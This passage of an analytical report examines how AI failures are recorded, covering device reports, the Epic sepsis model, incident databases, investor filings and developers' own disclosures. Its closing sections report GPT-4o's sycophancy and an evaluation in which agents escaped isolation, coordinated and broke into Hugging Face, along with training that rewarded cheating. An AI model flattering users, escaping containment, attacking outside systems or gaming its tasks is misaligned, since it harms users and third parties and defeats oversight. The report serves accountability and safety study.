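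All three rates probably exaggerate how well a problem report predicts a recall. A European safety notice announces a correction, which in some cases may be the same one as in the American recall. The model also appears to treat a problem as a fixed feature of the device, whether it was reported before or after the recall.

A bad interface can cause what the table counts as a usage problem, because "usage" describes what a person did with the device, not why they did it. The table therefore also doesn't show that usage problems are more than four times as common as interface problems. In one MAUDE report from the Covid-19 pandemic, someone working from home was planning a patient's radiotherapy on a laptop with a small screen. They appear to have clicked the wrong function by accident, which moved the area that the radiation would target. A later review missed the change, and the first treatment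 went to the wrong place. The report recorded no harm to the patient.

An analyst could reasonably code this as a usage problem, since the user clicked in the wrong place. It may also be an interface defect, if one stray click could move the target without an obvious warning. The hospital may have allowed staff to do the work on unsuitable equipment, or failed to train them to check a plan. Each of these problems would need a different remedy, but all of them could be coded as "usage". So among the 31 devices with usage problems, the number with poor interfaces could be close to seven or much higher.

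None of the 27 categories covers missing escalation or governance breakdown. A patient monitor's failure would get the same device code whether the hospital had ignored three complaints about it or received none. Babic and colleagues describe two reports about a remote monitoring system that failed to send emergency alerts to the intended staff. MAUDE classifies both as malfunctions, which is accurate for the software but does not show whether anyone had noticed the fault earlier or had the authority to take the system out of use. If these categories are the only evidence, escalation and governance must be recorded as *not examined* for every device. Some of the written descriptions may contain more, but a manufacturer has little reason to describe its own management and may know nothing about the hospital's.

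### The Epic sepsis model

Some failures do not show up in individual reports. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that predicts an 80 per cent chance of disease in a patient who turns out to be healthy. The device may still be working correctly, because one in five patients given an accurate 80 per cent prediction should be healthy. Its accuracy can be checked only by comparing its predictions with the outcomes for many patients.

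Researchers at the University of Michigan made this comparison for a model that predicts sepsis, a reaction to infection that can cause organs to fail. Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, had released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model regularly calculates a risk score from a patient's record and can alert staff if the score passes a threshold the hospital sets.

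*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. With an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67 per cent. It caught the other 843, so about one in eight of the stays it flagged involved sepsis.

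The number of sepsis patients the model caught overstates how much it helped, because doctors often recognise sepsis without it. Only 183 of those patients had not received timely antibiotics, and the model flagged 38 patients for each of them. The figures don't show that the 1,709 patients it missed went untreated, and the study was not designed to trace harm to particular alerts.

The usual measure of such a model is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The Michigan researchers found an AUROC of 0.63. Epic had reported a range of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*.

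#### Untested model, poor data or too many alerts?

Epic had tested its sepsis prediction model, but there was a dispute about what counted as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong but considered a definition based on billing codes too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients. Hospitals contributed to the problem too. A later study, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), notes that health systems commonly introduce such tools without validating them internally.

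A more specific explanation is the choice of data, since the original model used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection, so a score that rises in response may look accurate in a test without giving them new information. 2 Minute Medicine, a site that summarises medical research, describes a study of 77,582 patients by Kamran and colleagues that supports this. The model's AUROC was 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and lower for those made before the first sign of treatment.

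The Epic sepsis model's performance also varied between hospitals. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that it did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once. A good result at one hospital was therefore weak evidence that the model would work at another.

Alert fatigue, the explanation closest to an interface defect, occurs when staff stop responding because so many alerts are false. It cannot account for the 1,709 missed cases, because the model's scores for those patients never crossed the alert threshold. A hospital could have caught more of them by lowering the threshold, but at the expense of more false alerts. Wong, Otles and colleagues counted alerts and inferred that they would cause a large burden of fatigue. This is plausible, but the study did not observe how doctors responded, so it did not establish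 that staff ignored any true alerts.

Epic's second version, released in 2022, helps to separate these explanations. It uses a different type of model, and each hospital can tune it on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues ran both versions on the same patients at four US health systems, covering 227,091 hospital visits. The AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 for the original model and from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new one. Since the patients and the definition of sepsis were the same for both, the improvement must come from the model and its tuning, which is good evidence that these also accounted for much of the original weakness. The study can't show how much of the gain came from the new design and how much from local tuning.

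The comparison is limited because the researchers, on Epic's advice, left out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before a blood count was available. These patients made up 10 to 30 per cent of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

Local testing still matters for the new version. To catch 60 per cent of cases, the University of Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. At Emory's threshold, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60 per cent of its cases, and the screen might not have shown a problem.

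The new version is more accurate but still produces many false alerts. At the four sites, only 13 to 26 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis, largely because sepsis is uncommon. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, where the AUROC was highest, 1.8 per cent of the visits in the analysis involved sepsis. Out of 10,000 visits, that is 180 cases, of which the model would catch 108. It would also raise false alarms on about 390 of the other visits, or 4 per cent. A hospital can reduce repeated alerts by silencing further ones about the same patient for some hours, as the researchers recommend, but most of the patients flagged will still not have sepsis.

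The validation entry for the Epic case is *found*, because the original model was widely used without adequate evidence that it worked in each hospital. The interface entry is *not examined*, because counting alerts does not show whether their design misled anyone or delayed treatment. Escalation and governance are also *not examined*. More than 100 organisations were still using the original version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan results and three years after Epic released a replacement. Wong, Currey and colleagues reported that number but did not investigate who had decided to keep the original version or whether anyone had objected.

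## AI incident databases

The Epic sepsis model is incident 123 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI allegedly caused harm. Its entry, like every other, consists of published reports, mostly press coverage. Researchers counting AI failures across industries often use this database or one of two similar ones. All three cover a far wider range of systems than official device reports do, but their operators can't demand documents or question witnesses.

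### How the databases collect cases

The AI Incident Database is modelled on the shared accident records that have helped to make flying safer. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) explains that the comparison is imperfect because aviation records come from specialist investigators, whereas the database relies on what journalists have already published. The paper mentions a 2022 analysis of the Tempe crash that did extract detailed lessons, identifying 24 sources of risk. That analysis could draw on official investigations, which most incidents in the database never receive.

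The second database is the AIAAIC Repository, whose initials stand for "AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies". The third belongs to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compare the three definitions in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*.

| Database | How cases enter | What counts as an incident |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | The public submits reports and editors review them | An alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system |
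| AIAAIC Repository | Curators add cases, including public submissions | A sudden event that becomes public and causes or could cause harm |
| OECD monitor | Software groups news reports about the same event | An event in which AI directly or indirectly led to harm |

Suppose a driverless taxi brakes a few centimetres from a child. The first database would accept the case as a near harm, and the second probably would too if the event became public. The OECD would class it as a *hazard*, its term for something that could plausibly lead to harm. The OECD classes the use of smart glasses to cheat in exams as an incident, because students had actually cheated, and a warning about AI-assisted attacks on banks as a hazard. The explanations in both entries are labelled "AI generated".

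The cheating case also shows how broad these collections are. The students used the glasses as they intended, so a count of AI incidents includes cases that did not involve failed oversight.

Automation makes the OECD's collection much larger. The Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* reported in 2025 that the AI Incident Database held 1,140 incidents, while the OECD was adding about 330 reports a month. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged all three databases for *Whose Risks Count?*, after removing duplicates and OECD reports that described no actual harm. Of the 9,001 incidents that remained, 6,129 came from the OECD.

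### Which failures make the news

An incident enters these databases only if somebody publishes a report about it. Richards and colleagues note that the press prefers surprising or controversial events, and that only a small fraction of the incidents it covers reach the AI Incident Database. The reports there are almost all in English, so a wrongful arrest in Detroit is much more likely to be included than one in a country whose newspapers publish in another language. Richards and colleagues did not estimate how many foreign cases are missing. The OECD's monitor draws on news media worldwide, which may reduce this gap, but it still misses whatever the mainstream press ignores.

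Large technology firms developed or deployed the system in 35 per cent of the 962 incidents that Richards and colleagues examined. These firms may cause more harm than small ones because they have more users, but a chatbot's racist remark also gets more press coverage if the chatbot belongs to a famous company such as Google.

A few volunteers and editors have a large influence on what the database contains. Most people submit only one report, but some have submitted hundreds. Seven incidents concern ShotSpotter, a system that police use to locate gunfire, and a small team of the database's own editors supplied many of the reports about police technology. One frequent submitter said they stopped looking for articles about an incident when new ones added nothing or when they ran out of time. The number of reports on an incident is therefore a poor measure of public interest in it.

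Trends have the same weakness. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that the counts change continually, including those for past years. A surge in submissions in one month can look like a rise in AI incidents for the year.

### Known and potential causes

Press reports usually describe what happened and who suffered but seldom explain why the system failed, so anyone classifying causes has to infer them. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) proposes a method for making these inferences. McGregor had founded the AI Incident Database.

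An annotator first labels the system's goal, such as translation, which is nearly always obvious from the story. The annotator then looks up earlier incidents involving systems with the same goal to see what technology they used. Using this history and some expert knowledge, the annotator chooses a likely technology for the new case and then a likely technical cause, such as training data that represents some groups badly. The annotator also marks each label as "known" if it is nearly certain, or "potential" if it is more speculative but still has reasonable support.

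Researchers with doctoral-level expertise tried the method on 41 incidents. They marked 48.68 per cent of their labels "known" and 51.32 per cent "potential". These figures include the labels for goals, which are easy to assign, so they overstate how well the causes are established. The average incident had 1.20 labels for goals, 2.43 for technologies and 3.78 for causes. If all the goal labels were "known", only about 39 per cent of the technology and cause labels were.

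The method can also spread an early mistake through similar cases, because a guess about one translation failure becomes part of the evidence for the next. The "potential" label helps to prevent this only if later researchers keep it when they count cases.

Pittaras and McGregor covered only technical causes and left governance and human factors to future work. Under their scheme, an incident in which a manager ignored three complaints about biased data would get a label for the biased data but none for the manager's inaction.

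### Counting missing safeguards

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, tried to count organisational failures. They began with 1,365 records from the AI Incident Database and kept the 1,123 relevant incidents from 2020 to 2026. They then removed 555 cases of malicious misuse or misinformation and another 88 that mostly involved scams, impersonation or copyright disputes, which left 480.

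For each incident, a program searched the reports and the database's fields for signs of safeguards called for in the EU's AI Act, the EU's data protection law (the GDPR) and the voluntary risk framework from the US standards institute NIST. In the AI Act, *post-market monitoring* means that a provider keeps collecting information about how its system performs in use.

| Safeguard | Result | What the program looked for |
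|---|---|---|
| Post-market monitoring | No evidence in 77.1% | How the incident came to light, plus words about monitoring |
| Accountability structures | "Absent" in 91.5% | Words about responsibility or investigation |
| Incident response plans | "Absent" in 92.7% | Words about remedies or corrections |
| Withdrawal of the system | Present in 57.5% | Words such as recall, suspension or shutdown |

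These results depend on what news stories mention, so they don't directly measure governance breakdown, and the word "absent" is misleading. A reporter covering a wrongful arrest has little reason to mention whether the police had put someone in charge of their facial recognition software, and if the story doesn't mention it, the program finds no keyword. Uber did check its operators' camera footage before the Tempe crash, though inadequately, and a keyword search of the first news stories would probably have missed those checks.

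The researchers acknowledge that missing documentation may reflect either a real failure or a limit of the reporting, and they have a category called "insufficient evidence", but they use it unevenly. They put 92.2 per cent of the 219 incidents to which they applied the GDPR in that category. For monitoring under the AI Act, they classed 370 of 480 incidents as non-compliant, and their other figures leave only about 65 for "insufficient evidence". News stories are unlikely to be so much more informative about monitoring than about data protection. Most of the 370 should be classed as *not examined* under the rule applied to Hawaii and Tempe.

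The study states that 99.6 per cent of incidents lacked evidence of a data protection impact assessment, which the GDPR requires before some risky uses of personal data. This result has an even less certain basis, because the requirement is not among the nine provisions the study lists as coded, and organisations seldom publish such assessments.

#### The 24 incidents detected internally

Mumtaz and colleagues consider their comparison of internal and external detection the most consequential finding. Organisations' own monitoring detected 24 of the 480 incidents, while journalists, users, regulators and others revealed the other 456. They classed 87.5 per cent of the internally detected incidents as at least partly compliant with the monitoring duty, compared with 5.3 per cent of those detected externally.

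Part of this difference comes from how monitoring was measured. The program used the way an incident came to light as evidence of monitoring, so incidents that companies detected themselves were more likely to be counted as monitored. The researchers report a statistical test showing that chance is very unlikely to explain the gap, but the test can't correct for this overlap between the two measures.

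The comparison under the NIST framework depends less on detection, although it also includes keywords about monitoring. Under this framework, 95.8 per cent of internally detected incidents showed high or moderate alignment, against 58.1 per cent of the others. The ratio between the two rates is 1.65, compared with about 17 in the previous comparison.

The 5 per cent share of internal detection also does not show how often companies catch their own failures. If a bank's staff notice a faulty loan model and switch it off before anyone loses money, there is usually no news story. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of production incidents in generative AI cloud services, where people reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents and automated monitors presumably caught most of the rest. Those incidents probably include many technical faults that would never qualify for a public database, but the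 contrast shows that the figure depends strongly on whose records a researcher uses.

#### Duties that did not yet apply

The AI Act became law in 2024, but the sample begins in 2020. The Act's monitoring duty covers only providers of high-risk systems, but the 77.1 per cent figure is a share of all 480 incidents. Some incidents happened outside Europe, where the Act often does not apply, and the NIST framework is voluntary. "Non-compliance" therefore does not mean that anyone broke the law, and Mumtaz and colleagues say that their coding is no substitute for a legal judgement.

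One could defend the study by treating the provisions as a checklist of good practice, since monitoring a medical algorithm was sensible in 2021 whether or not a law required it. That answers the objection about when and where the law applied, but not the problem of information missing from the news reports.

The researchers also caution that 24 incidents is a small group, that organisations that monitor their systems may be better run in other ways, and that the database probably omits many problems that companies solved privately. They want experts to check the automated coding. Even so, they use the 24 cases to project that compliance with the AI Act could rise from below 10 per cent to above 85 per cent, though they warn against reading this as a causal estimate. The projection has little value because the measure is circular.

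The finding on withdrawals is more useful. Journalists are likely to report the suspension of a system, so a mention of one is stronger evidence than the absence of other details from a report. If the keywords are reliable, organisations often acted eventually, usually after outsiders had found the harm. But a keyword search could mistake an employee's suspension for a system's.

### Over-reliance and the missing interface category

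For *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people who build software on top of existing AI models and turned their concerns into eight categories. Two researchers then independently labelled 874 incidents from the AI Incident Database by hand. An incident could have more than one label. In the trial rounds, the researchers' agreement reached 0.71, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

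| Type of failure | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Unreliable performance | 50.3% |
| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 32.4% |
| Irresponsible or unintended use, including over-reliance | 30.9% |
| Malicious use | 27.7% |

Each of the four categories concerning data and privacy accounted for less than 8 per cent. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the database's user-facing perspective. For example, a passer-by can see a car run a red light but not its training data.

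The category in the third row of the table is the closest to human oversight, but it combines several problems. In a typical case, a company automated layoffs without human review. This would be a governance breakdown, since managers chose to leave people out. The same label could apply when a driver trusts an assistance system because the dashboard shows no sign of trouble, which may be an interface defect. The "usage" code in device reports also combines several problems.

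Gao and colleagues also surveyed 86 practitioners, who rated irresponsible use the least important of the eight concerns. The researchers interpret this as a lack of attention to a common type of failure. The scores hardly support that interpretation, because all eight were between 4.21 and 4.56 out of 5.

None of these studies has a category for interface defects, and none codes missing escalation. The classification schemes that Sidhu and colleagues survey don't appear to cover these either. Some sort incidents by technical cause or kind of harm, and one sorts them by whether a person or an AI caused the problem, whether it was intentional and when it arose. The AI Incident Database hosts several of these schemes, but nobody has applied any of them to all its records. The survey covers schemes rather than every study that has used the databases, so someone may have coded interface defects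 in a smaller sample.

The nearest labels are much broader. Allmendinger and colleagues record whether a harm arose in the system's capabilities, its interaction with people or its wider effects on society. A misleading display would belong under interaction, but so would many conversations with a chatbot that worked as designed. Mumtaz and colleagues include "HCI issues" (problems in human-computer interaction) among their risk categories and propose the lightest of three levels of supervision for them. They base the levels partly on rates of non-compliance, so gaps in news coverage could affect how closely an organisation checks its interfaces.

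Better coding would solve this only if the source material also improved. Richards and colleagues found 41 incidents in which Teslas crashed. In the database's summary of one, a car on Autopilot "failed to see a parked fire truck", but the summary doesn't include what the display was showing the driver. The number of interface defects in the databases is therefore unknown, and it would be a mistake to assume it is zero.

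### Who answers for the harm

Richards and colleagues used the same database to study how people and organisations respond after an incident, a question for which news reports are better evidence. In 2023, the database's editors began tagging official responses from developers and deployers, partly hoping to learn what had gone wrong. By March 2025 they had tagged 163 reports covering 48 incidents.

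Only five of the 163 reports tagged as official responses met the paper's definition of one. (The paper gives the total as 64 in one place, but that does not fit its statement that 97 per cent failed to meet the definition.) One was Microsoft's blog post after its chatbot Tay published racist messages in 2016. Another came from the operator of a security robot that had collided with a 16-month-old boy in a shopping centre. The organisations promised to improve, but gave no useful account of what they had learned or would do differently.

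More often, a spokesperson answered a journalist's question and blamed somebody else. The publisher of Sports Illustrated blamed a supplier for articles that appeared to have AI-generated authors. The sepsis model's developer said through a spokesperson that customers could tailor the model to their own practice. That response had some merit, given the lack of local testing, but it explained little about the developer's own tests.

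Incidents were not more likely to receive a response when the responsible party was known. The same organisation had developed and deployed the system in 45 per cent of all incidents, but in only a third of those with tagged responses. Incidents in which both the developer and deployer were unknown, most of them involving deepfakes, were about three times as common among incidents with responses as in the whole database. Most responses to these incidents came from victims, parents or lawmakers. For example, after students at a New Jersey high school circulated fake nude images of their classmates, parents organised meetings and politicians proposed new laws.

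Companies did more when a regulator could compel them. The study also suggests that organisations get better treatment than individuals. Microsoft published a blog post when Tay had harmed users, but opened an investigation within a month when it had harmed another organisation. This compares two cases with different harms. Governments rarely responded. The exception was Detroit, where the police changed their rules on facial recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit.

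The Tesla cases complicate Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone, in which the human operator takes the blame. A pattern of similar crashes is harder to attribute to one careless driver, and when Teslas on Autopilot repeatedly hit parked emergency vehicles, some journalists blamed the company and asked why it was allowed to sell an unfinished system.

### What companies tell their investors

Explanations might also appear in company filings. Companies listed in the United States must tell investors about risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence, October 2026), Chincholikar and Chawla checked how many incidents appear in these filings.

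One study took 1,389 incidents dated from 2019 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database and matched 307 of them to 21 listed US companies. Most of the others involved private companies, or organisations that the researchers could not identify with confidence. The researchers then read what each company filed in the 12 months after the incident.

| Strongest disclosure found | Incidents |
|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 |
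| A directly related legal consequence | 3 |
| General language about a similar technology or harm | 278 |
| Nothing related | 22 |

Companies made substantive disclosures about seven of the 307 incidents (2.3 per cent). The general language often had little to do with the event, and it matched both the technology and the harm in only 84 of the 278 cases. The incidents that companies disclosed tended to have large financial or legal effects. The property firm Zillow reported an impact of about $304 million, and General Motors reported $478 million for its driverless taxi business, Cruise.

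Chincholikar and Chawla stress that none of this implies a breach of the law. Someone can lose a job because of a wrongful arrest without any effect on a large company's profits. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft account for 238 of the 307 incidents. The five companies with the most incidents disclosed three of their 254, while the other 16 disclosed four of 53. This difference is consistent with the same harm mattering less to investors in a bigger company, but seven disclosures are too few to establish a pattern.

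Allmendinger and colleagues reached a similar result with a larger sample and a different question. They examined whether the company involved in each of 1,901 incidents had warned investors about that type of risk, before or after the event. In half of the cases, it had not. Companies had disclosed the relevant risk for 67 per cent of system failures, but for only 2 per cent of harms to society at large, such as damage to the news media or to elections. They reported fewer than 2 per cent of the specific incidents. The two studies are not fully independent, because both draw on the AI Incident Database.

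*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) covers more than 7,000 companies and finds that the share mentioning AI risk in their annual filings rose from 4 per cent in 2020 to over 43 per cent in 2024. Many of the statements were generic. Investors can learn from them that AI might fail, but seldom which system failed, who noticed or how long it stayed in use.

Mandatory reporting could produce better records, although the public may not see them. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, but not to publish those reports.

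## What AI developers have disclosed about their own failures

A developer has records of its own systems that journalists cannot see, such as test results, alerts, staff messages and on-call notes. It can therefore explain causes that the press reports in incident databases usually leave out. But where no law requires a report, the developer decides whether to publish one, when to publish it and what to omit.

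Most of the accounts below come from OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT. This doesn't show that OpenAI fails more often than its competitors, because this section covers only failures that companies have disclosed.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, to the chatbot's users. It was *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, reinforced their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the problem, reported that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, called that account "relatively thin". He was much happier with the second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, which explained how OpenAI had decided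 to release the new version.

OpenAI checked each update in four ways. It ran automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, and separate safety tests. Experienced staff talked to the model to see how it behaved. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new version to a small number of users and measured how they reacted.

The automated tests of OpenAI's April update generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI released the update on the basis of the favourable results despite the testers' unease, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

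The A/B test was badly suited to finding this fault. Suppose a user asks whether she should leave her job to sell homemade candles. One version of the model calls it a brilliant idea, and the other asks how long her savings would last. She may well give the first answer a thumbs-up, so a test that counts thumbs-ups will favour flattery. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals. Because training and testing both rewarded approval, the test was unlikely to expose a fault that the training had encouraged. Kroll and colleagues' warning about counting layers of defence applies here, because two of the layers had the same weakness. The ratings were only one suspected cause. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together caused the problem.

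OpenAI's validation was inadequate because it had no launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time and its researchers were studying related problems. There was also a governance gap, because the safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, and the company reviewed the model's general behaviour less formally. OpenAI has since promised to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when A/B test results look good.

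It is harder to say whether escalation failed. The testers' doubts reached the decision-makers, who launched anyway, which fits the definition. But the testers had not identified the fault, and a vague remark is easier to recognise as a warning in hindsight. Expert testers may feel uneasy about many updates that turn out harmless, and we would need to know how often that happens to judge how much weight their unease deserved in April.

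By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. It began restoring the previous version on Monday, three days after it finished releasing the update. OpenAI's account mentions risks to mental health but no particular injured user, so the case may be closer to a near miss than an incident. The account uses "we" throughout, so it doesn't show who overruled the testers.

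### Tumbler Ridge

In February 2026 an 18-year-old, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) describes the shooting and the legal dispute over what OpenAI had known.

OpenAI's automated systems had flagged Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account in June 2025, eight months before the shooting. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, the Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees discussed alerting the police and that management decided against it. OpenAI confirmed part of this. In Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026), the company said it had considered referring the account to the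 Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) but concluded that the activity did not meet its threshold. It banned the account instead. Van Rootselaar opened a second one, which OpenAI says it did not discover until after the shooting.

OpenAI contacted the police only after the attack. *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026) quotes a police spokesman confirming that contact. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the authorities, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town* (2026).

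#### Who made the decision?

Thirty people who were at the school filed complaints against OpenAI on 2 September. They allege that its investigators judged the conversations a credible threat and recommended telling the police. They also allege that Chris Lehane's global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled the investigators, and that Altman approved the decision. One complaint makes the claim about Lehane "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a plaintiff believes but has not yet proved.

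Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR that it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the decision or that the investigators reported to Lehane. Kwon said that the investigators and the legal department reported to him, and denied that public relations had played any part. In the remarks NPR quoted, he did not say who had made the decision.

Both sides therefore accept that OpenAI considered a referral and decided against it. They disagree about who decided and why. The province of British Columbia has since filed its own lawsuit, which also claims that reviewers advised OpenAI to notify the police, according to Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*. Until a court tests the claim, the second lawsuit adds little evidence for it, because the province may have no separate source.

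#### Was this a failure to escalate?

OpenAI's software flagged the conversations, employees read them, managers considered them and the company closed the account. The case still counts as missing escalation, because closing an account does not stop someone from attacking a school, and the police, who could have visited her home, never received the warning. One could argue instead that the process worked but led to a bad decision. Nobody knows what the police would have found or done in June 2025.

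OpenAI had a reason to set a high threshold for reporting users to the police. Many people write violent fiction or say things in anger that they don't mean, and reporting all of them would send officers to innocent people's homes. If one in a thousand flagged users were dangerous, reporting every flagged user would produce 999 unnecessary referrals for each useful one. The real proportion matters a great deal, but it can't be estimated from a single terrible case.

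The chat history would show how clear the warning was, but OpenAI has refused to give it to the provincial government, according to British Columbia's attorney general (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). She said this while announcing the province's lawsuit, so she had an interest in presenting the company as secretive. Still, the refusal means the province has to argue about the threshold without seeing the messages OpenAI applied it to. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR that the only people examining such safety systems are those who profit from them. He left before these events, so his criticism concerns the arrangement in general.

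### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit security flaws in software. The models ran as *agents*, working through tasks on their own with software tools. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so the test would show the models' full abilities, and relied on isolating the agents from the internet and from each other. The isolation failed, and between 11 and 13 July agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

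OpenAI published its *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* on 26 August. The same day, researchers at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

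The timeline below follows OpenAI's report, except that Wijk and colleagues supplied the information about who approved the restart on 7 July.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI describes no response |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents in an ExploitGym test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
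| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that a shared software service had been compromised | OpenAI took the service offline and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | | OpenAI approved a restart of the tests |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly disclosed an attack on its systems | The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A new alert showed unusual activity inside OpenAI | Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
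| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the attack | It told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | | OpenAI told the public |

OpenAI learned of its role in the attack on Hugging Face partly by luck, while investigating a 19 July alert set off by activity that played no part in the attack. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among the agents' files and asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, called this his favourite detail. Hugging Face might eventually have identified OpenAI anyway, because its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server.

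OpenAI (2026) announced the incident under a headline about the two companies partnering "to address security incident during model evaluation". Readers of the headline alone would not have learned that one company's models had broken into the other's systems.

#### Three chances to stop

The first known sighting came more than six weeks before the breach, and the alert of 27 June came two weeks before it. OpenAI states that the leaders responsible for incident response were not aware of the message board or its significance in early July. The responders had already connected the June alert to a message board, but this information was not escalated to the leaders.

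OpenAI doesn't explain why the on-call staff advised against stopping the test. ExploitGym was supposed to make agents attack software, so the staff may have taken signs of hacking on the network as evidence that the test was working. If so, they needed a rule for telling intended attacks from unintended ones, which a better alert would not have given them.

OpenAI's response on 5 July was stronger but too narrow, because it treated the event only as a security fault when it was also a fault in the models' behaviour. OpenAI repaired the flaw in the shared service, removed the agents' access and reported the flaw to the service's developer. The agents still tended to look for ways out, and within about a day of the restart they were online again. In its report, OpenAI acknowledges that such behaviour doesn't fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incident, and promises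 clearer rules about who can pause a test, isolate a system or approve a restart.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) said in its summary of the report that the company had missed and failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI wrote more mildly that some early signals, in hindsight, "could have triggered an earlier response". Hindsight does make the signs look clearer than they were, and the attack surprised even one of the outside investigators, as the title of Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* indicates. But the test's agents were communicating when they were meant to be isolated, and that was reason enough to stop the test, even if nobody could predict an attack on Hugging Face.

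#### Impossible tasks

Some ExploitGym tasks probably had no legitimate solution. In OpenAI's internal tests no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 per cent. Yet these accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. If those figures count each task once, an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

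The comparison is good evidence that the test itself encouraged the behaviour, although an unsolved task is not always impossible, and difficult tasks also give agents more time to stray from the task. Wijk and colleagues reached the same conclusion from the agents' written reasoning. They cite an estimate by the test's creators that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets cannot be exploited in the intended way.

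The models' training had also contributed. After the breach, OpenAI reviewed its earlier training runs and found that agents had sometimes been rewarded for cheating and for probing their surroundings, and that both behaviours became more common as training continued. A similar review before the July tests might have exposed the problem. Validation was therefore inadequate for the tasks, the models and the environment meant to contain them.

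#### What the new monitoring would have changed

OpenAI has expanded its automated monitoring of the agents' *chain of thought*, the text in which a model works through a problem. It claims the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but OpenAI revised the system after the attack, when it knew what to look for. Another alert would also have achieved little if staff had again decided to let the test continue.

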